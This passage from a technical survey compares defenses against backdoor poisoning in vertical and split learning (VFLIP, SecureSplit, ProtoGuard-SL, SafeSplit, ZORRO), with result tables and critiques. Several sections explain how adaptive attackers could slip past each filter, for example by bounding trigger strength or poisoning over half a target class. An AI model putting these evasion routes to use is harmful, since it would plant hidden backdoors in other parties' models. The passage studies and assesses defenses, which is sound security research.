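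Noise works better against light poisoning. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning budget of 10% for attackers who had to infer the labels and 50% for attackers who knew them. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy.

| Defense | One attacker of four, 10% | One attacker of four, 50% | Three attackers of eight, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% / 76.8% | 99.8% / 75.5% | 100% / 71.6% |
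| Noise on gradients | 20.4% / 75.0% | 64.1% / 75.5% | 94.6% / 70.6% |
| Noise on embeddings | 83.0% / 73.2% | 99.8% / 74.3% | 100% / 69.4% |
| Pruning | 79.2% / 75.3% | 99.8% / 74.9% | 98.9% / 70.6% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 64.8% / 73.4% | 99.8% / 74.1% | 100% / 71.3% |
| VFLIP | 3.2% / 75.2% | 2.8% / 73.9% | 5.7% / 68.4% |

Clipping and noising the gradients appears to be a reasonable defense in the first column but useless in the last. The first two columns differ in more than the budget, since the attackers in the second also knew the labels and began poisoning earlier. But in a separate sweep of budgets from 10% to 90%, Cho and colleagues again found that this noise partly stopped VILLAIN at small budgets and that ASR rose significantly as the budget grew.

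These percentages look much larger than those of Dou and colleagues, mostly because the denominators differ. Cho and colleagues do not define theirs, but a clean-label attacker can poison at most 10% of CIFAR-10, so their 50% almost certainly means half of the target class, or 5% of all training images. A budget of 90% would then be 9% of the images, and both sweeps would end at about the same point.

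Rules such as the trimmed mean and MultiKrum must be adapted for split learning, which has no updates to average. Dou and colleagues apply them to the joined embeddings of the training samples and train the top model on what remains. The rules fit this setting poorly because the embeddings of a cat and a truck should differ, whereas honest updates in federated learning are all meant to improve the same model. A rule that discards unusual embeddings can therefore easily discard ordinary pictures. In their CIFAR-10 tests with one malicious party, MultiKrum lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points under every attack they tried.

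### VFLIP: checking each party against the others

VFLIP compares the embeddings of different parties for the same sample. It works when the model makes predictions, after training has finished:

1. The server trains an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, on the embeddings from the last pass over the training data. It hides some parties' embeddings and trains the network to predict them from the others.
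2. For a new input, the server uses each party's embedding on its own to predict every other party's embedding. If the prediction for party $i$ is too far from what party $i$ sent, that counts as one vote against $i$. The limit is usually the average error on the training data plus two standard deviations.
3. The server removes an embedding if the votes against it number more than half the parties.
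4. The autoencoder rebuilds all the embeddings from the remaining ones, and the top model uses the rebuilt versions.

VFLIP exploits the clean-label restriction, under which the trigger appears only on training samples of the target class, such as birds. The autoencoder may well learn that a triggered embedding goes with the other parties' bird embeddings. When the attacker later puts the trigger on a truck, the triggered embedding doesn't match what the autoencoder predicts from the honest parties' truck embeddings. Poisoning more birds does not remove this mismatch, which is probably why VFLIP's protection stayed stable as the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 90%.

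An attacker who knows about VFLIP can try to remove the mismatch by putting the trigger on samples of other classes during the last pass. Cho and colleagues found that this raised ASR under VFLIP only slightly. It also made the attack much weaker even without a defense, because those samples taught the top model to ignore the trigger.

VFLIP is more sensitive to the number of malicious parties than to the number of poisoned samples. With eight parties, removing an embedding takes at least five votes. If three parties are malicious, all five honest parties must vote against each attacker, unless another attacker's embedding also produces a vote. If four are malicious, the honest parties cannot reach five votes on their own. Cho and colleagues therefore assume that fewer than half the parties are malicious.

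With two parties, the most common number in BVBench, the same published rule can never remove anything, because removal takes two votes and there is only one other party to produce one. The autoencoder still rebuilds every embedding, and any errors it makes reach the top model. This may be part of why VFLIP reduced clean accuracy so much in BVBench, although it also did badly there with five parties.

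### SecureSplit: filtering the training embeddings

Dou and colleagues designed SecureSplit to stop the top model from learning the backdoor in the first place. In each training round, the server filters the joined embeddings of the samples:

1. **Compression.** An algorithm called UMAP reduces each embedding to two dimensions while trying to keep neighboring embeddings close together. This should remove noise that hides small differences.
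2. **Expansion.** A polynomial kernel transformation maps the two numbers back to the original number of dimensions. It combines them in nonlinear ways, which should enlarge the remaining differences between clean and poisoned embeddings.
3. **Center.** The server takes the median of each coordinate over all the expanded embeddings.
4. **Radius.** It finds the smallest radius $R$ around this center that contains at least half the embeddings.
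5. **Adjustment.** It enlarges the radius according to the variance $\sigma$ of the expanded embeddings and keeps every embedding within

$$R_{\mathrm{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R$$

The default $\alpha$ is 1.5. Suppose ten embeddings lie at distances 1 through 10 from the center. Five are within 5, so $R = 5$. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the adjusted radius is 7.5 and the server keeps seven embeddings. If $\sigma = 8.5$, the adjusted radius is only 5.5 and the server keeps five. Dou and colleagues reason that poisoning increases the variance, so a high variance should make the filter stricter.

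The formula depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every expanded embedding by ten multiplies $R$ by ten and the variance by 100. At $\sigma = 1$ the filter enlarges the radius by 40%, but after this scaling the increase would be only 1%, even though the embeddings have the same shape. A server would therefore have to tune $\alpha$ to its own model.

Tests with parts of the method removed show that the transformation matters most. Under VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, keeping the nearest half of the original embeddings gave an ASR of 61% and a clean accuracy of 78%. Keeping the nearest half after compression and expansion gave 4% and 82%. Enlarging the radius then raised clean accuracy to 85%, but also raised ASR by two points. Replacing the radius with k-means, a standard clustering method, gave an ASR of 19%.

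SecureSplit kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% for all five attacks at every poisoning rate tested, from 0.5% to 10%. ASR also stayed below 10% when Dou and colleagues varied the trigger strength from 0.5 to 8.

### From one malicious party to three

Dou and colleagues also compared one malicious party out of four with three out of eight. If all parties hold equal shares, the attackers' share of the features rises from 25% to 37.5%. The table shows ASR and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in FLAME, groups embeddings here instead of updates.

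| Defense | VILLAIN, one of four | VILLAIN, three of eight | BadVFL, one of four | BadVFL, three of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 84% | 97% / 78% | 47% / 80% | 87% / 80% |
| Pruning | 67% / 80% | 85% / 79% | 42% / 80% | 78% / 79% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 48% / 82% | 88% / 72% | 30% / 78% | 73% / 81% |
| Noise on embeddings | 57% / 83% | 89% / 78% | 35% / 82% | 85% / 83% |
| Trimmed mean | 57% / 83% | 86% / 82% | 40% / 77% | 82% / 83% |
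| MultiKrum | 48% / 77% | 82% / 72% | 34% / 64% | 79% / 70% |
| HDBSCAN | 55% / 82% | 94% / 80% | 44% / 80% | 88% / 76% |
| VFLIP | 17% / 76% | 23% / 74% | 13% / 76% | 24% / 74% |
| SecureSplit | 6% / 85% | 4% / 86% | 4% / 85% | 6% / 83% |

The attack success rate was still 73% or more with three attackers when the defense was pruning, noise or one of the borrowed rules. Results changed little only for the two defenses built for embeddings.

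An attacker who knows SecureSplit's center and radius can search for the strongest trigger that still falls within that radius. This raised the attack success rate to 8% with one attacker and 14% with three. The search adjusts only the trigger's strength, so an attacker who looked for a trigger direction that the compression step hides might do better.

The clean accuracies are harder to accept. With three attackers using VILLAIN, SecureSplit raised clean accuracy from 78% to 86%. That gain is surprising because filters discard training data, and poisoning 1% of the data should not lower clean accuracy by eight points. Dou and colleagues also describe their CIFAR-10 bottom models as fully connected networks, which usually do much worse on photos than convolutional ones. Cho and colleagues reached at most 77% to 78% in the same four-party arrangement with VGG19, a convolutional network. The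 ranking of the defenses may still be right, but someone else needs to test it.

### ProtoGuard-SL: a separate standard for each class

SecureSplit uses one center for all classes. *ProtoGuard-SL* (which shares an author with SecureSplit but does not compare itself with it) uses the server's labels to judge each sample against its own class:

1. For each class $c$, the server takes the median of each coordinate over the embeddings with that label. The result is the class prototype $p_c$.
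2. It describes each embedding $E_k$ by its cosine similarity to every prototype, which gives a list $v_k$ with one entry per class.
3. It takes the median of these lists within each class as the typical pattern $\mu_c$. The consistency score is the distance from the typical pattern of the sample's class, $s_k = \lVert v_k - \mu_{y_k} \rVert$, where $y_k$ is the label.
4. It ranks the scores within each class and computes

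$$p_k = \frac{\left|\{s \in S_c : s \ge s_k\}\right| + 1}{|S_c| + 1}$$

where $S_c$ is the set of scores in the class. It keeps a sample only if $p_k$ exceeds a cutoff $\alpha$, which is unrelated to SecureSplit's $\alpha$.

With three classes (birds, cats and trucks), the typical pattern for birds might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). A clean bird with similarities of (0.88, 0.22, 0.1) scores 0.03. A poisoned bird with similarities of (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) scores 0.32, so it ranks as far less typical.

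Because the filter uses ranks, it discards a fixed share of each class regardless of the scores. The default cutoff of 0.5 removes about half of every class, even when no data is poisoned. The next table gives ASR and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at other cutoffs. The SplitNN attack replaces embeddings of target-class samples with a trigger.

| Cutoff | Share of each class kept | VILLAIN | SplitNN attack | BadVFL |
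|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 70% | 68% / 74% | 69% / 74% | 46% / 82% |
| 0.5 | about 50% | 6% / 83% | 5% / 85% | 3% / 84% |
| 0.7 | about 30% | 5% / 82% | 7% / 82% | 4% / 83% |
| 0.9 | about 10% | 9% / 57% | 4% / 52% | 3% / 52% |

The default poisoning rate of 5% explains the jump between 0.3 and 0.5 if it is a share of all the training images. In that case, 2,500 images are poisoned, which is half of the target class. A cutoff of 0.3 discards at most about 1,500 of them, so at least 1,000 stay in training however well the ranking works. That is 2% of the dataset, twice VILLAIN's usual budget. A cutoff of 0.5 discards about 2,500 images, which is just enough to remove all the poisoned ones if they all rank above every clean image.

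The right cutoff therefore depends on the attacker's budget, which the defender does not know. A defender who expects light poisoning could use a low cutoff and keep most of the data, but a heavier attack would then get through. A cutoff of 0.7 leaves more room for error and lowered clean accuracy by at most three points here. The loss would probably be larger on a small dataset, because this cutoff keeps only 30% of each class.

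With the default cutoff, the attack success rate was between 3% and 8% on CIFAR-10, house numbers and bank marketing records. All of these results in the main paper use a 5% poisoning rate. The sweep over poisoning rates is in a supplement.

### What a clean majority requires

SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL both rely on medians, so they need clean samples to be in the majority, SecureSplit across the whole training set and ProtoGuard-SL within each class. A clean-label attacker concentrates its poison in one class, so it can break ProtoGuard-SL's condition at a lower overall poisoning rate. The table gives the overall poisoning rates, assuming balanced classes and perfect label inference.

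| Number of classes | Rate at which half the target class is poisoned | Highest rate possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

With ten classes of equal size, 5% of all samples is half of one class. At any poisoning rate above that, the target class's prototype can become a typical poisoned embedding, and the filter would then keep the poisoned samples and discard the clean ones. ProtoGuard-SL's tests on CIFAR-10 are at this limit if their rate refers to all samples. Mistakes in label inference may have helped the defense, because if 10% of the attacker's guesses were wrong, only 45% of the target class would carry the trigger.

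SecureSplit's condition is much easier to meet. A clean-label attacker could violate it only if the target class held at least half the samples. Dou and colleagues instead justify the condition by arguing that an attacker who poisoned most of the data would be easy to detect.

The sweep goes up to 10%, the most that a clean-label attacker can poison on CIFAR-10. It does not support a general claim about high budgets, because the attacker could poison several times as much on a task with two or three classes, and the sweep used only one malicious party among four.

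A defense's success at 10%, the top of the range, is also ambiguous, because every image of the target class then carries the trigger and a perfect filter would discard the entire class. A model that no longer trains on birds will gradually stop predicting them, so its ASR for that target will fall whether or not it has learned the trigger. Dou and colleagues began poisoning at round 80 of 120, when the model had already learned the class, which would hide some of this damage. Overall clean accuracy can hide it too, since losing one class of ten lowers it by at most ten points. Clean accuracy on the target class would measure the damage better.

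Neither filter can stop the attack by Liu and colleagues that manipulates embeddings only at prediction time. VFLIP at least checks embeddings at that stage.

### When clients train in turn

In another form of split learning, each client holds complete samples and their labels but lacks the computing power to train a large model. The client keeps the first layers (the head) and the last layers (the tail), and a server runs the large middle part (the backbone). Clients train one after another, each passing its head and tail to the next.

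When split learning clients hold the labels and train in turn, a malicious client can relabel samples and poison up to 100% of its local data. Because the clients' models aren't averaged, the next client starts from the malicious client's full model, and only later honest training can weaken the backdoor.

*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) runs on the server, which stores the backbones from the last $N$ turns, where $N$ is the number of clients. After each turn, the server scores every stored backbone on two measures. The first splits the backbone's latest change into frequency components and measures how far the low-frequency part is from those of the other backbones' changes. The second measures how abruptly the direction of the parameters has shifted. A backbone passes if its scores are among the $N/2 + 1$ lowest on both measures. If the newest backbone fails, the server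 goes back to the most recent one that passed, and the next client continues from there with the matching head and tail.

With ten clients, SafeSplit assumes that at most four are malicious. Six backbones pass each measure, so at least two always pass both. The filter always rejects at least four of the ten stored backbones, so it discards honest work even when there is no attack. After 50 rounds without an attack, clean accuracy was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it.

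*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to the clients and does not assume that most of them are honest. Each client receives three earlier versions of the head and tail, trains a new one from the recommended version, and scores all four by the size of the low-frequency part of their changes. A large change suggests that someone trained the model to contradict what it had learned. The client drops the version with the highest score and recommends the one with the lowest. It must also send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it did these calculations correctly without revealing the model. The proof prevents a malicious client from faking the scores, but not from training on poisoned data.

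To keep training moving, ZORRO multiplies the newest version's score by 0.7 and divides the oldest one's by 0.7. Suppose the earlier versions score 10, 9 and 11, from oldest to newest, and the new one scores 12. The adjusted scores are 14.3, 9, 11 and 8.4, so the client drops the oldest version and recommends the newest. If a poisoned new version scores 30, its adjusted score is 21, and the client drops it. But if it scores 12.5, its adjusted score is 8.75, and the next client would train on it. An attacker can succeed if its change is at most about 1.4 times as large as the smallest alternative.

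Both papers varied the local poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, with two malicious clients out of ten. They used different backdoors, so the columns are comparable only within each paper. Each cell in the first three result columns gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by clean accuracy. The last column gives the share of rounds in which ZORRO dropped a poisoned version, counting only rounds where one was available.

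| Local poisoning rate | No defense (SafeSplit tests) | SafeSplit | ZORRO | Poisoned version dropped (ZORRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.3% / 68.4% | 0% / 64.7% | 3.2% / 73.5% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 88.7% / 67.9% | 0% / 65.1% | 3.2% / 73.5% | 94.2% |
| 75% | 59.3% / 66.6% | 0% / 62.7% | 3.2% / 73.5% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 24.0% / 51.0% | 0% / 64.5% | 3.2% / 73.5% | 98.9% |

Holding at a 100% poisoning rate is weak evidence of a strong defense, because the undefended attack in the SafeSplit tests was weakest at that rate. It was strongest at 50%, and at 100% it also ruined clean accuracy. Rieger and colleagues suggest that a fully poisoned client overfits to one label and that honest clients easily undo the result. ZORRO also finds poisoned versions more reliably as the rate rises. Rates below 25% would be a harder test for both defenses, but neither sweep includes them.

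ZORRO's ASR and clean accuracy are identical at all four poisoning rates. This is plausible if no client ever continued from a poisoned version, since the honest clients would then have trained identically each time. With a perfect filter, which used the true list of poisoned versions, the ASR was 2.8%. Among attacks designed to evade ZORRO, the highest ASR was 6.2%, when the attackers disguised their changes with noise.

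Sheybani and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients. As it grew, ASR stayed close to the perfect filter's, but clean accuracy fell with and without the defense because fewer honest clients contributed data. ZORRO can work without an honest majority because it selects the version with the lowest score, even if that is the only clean one. It does need at least one clean version to start from, and most experiments began with three rounds of honest training. If no clean model is available, every client first trains a version from the same random starting point, and the last client selects the best.

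SafeSplit did less well when Dou and colleagues tested it in this sequential setting with two malicious clients of ten. ASR on CIFAR-10 was 32%, compared with 4% for an adapted version of SecureSplit. The exception for ZORRO was handwritten digits, where ASR averaged 37% because of one of the three runs, even though ZORRO had dropped every poisoned version. Sheybani and colleagues then trained three models on clean data alone and found that each classified every image with the trigger, a white rectangle in the corner, as a single digit. If that digit is the attacker's target, ASR is 100% without any poisoning.
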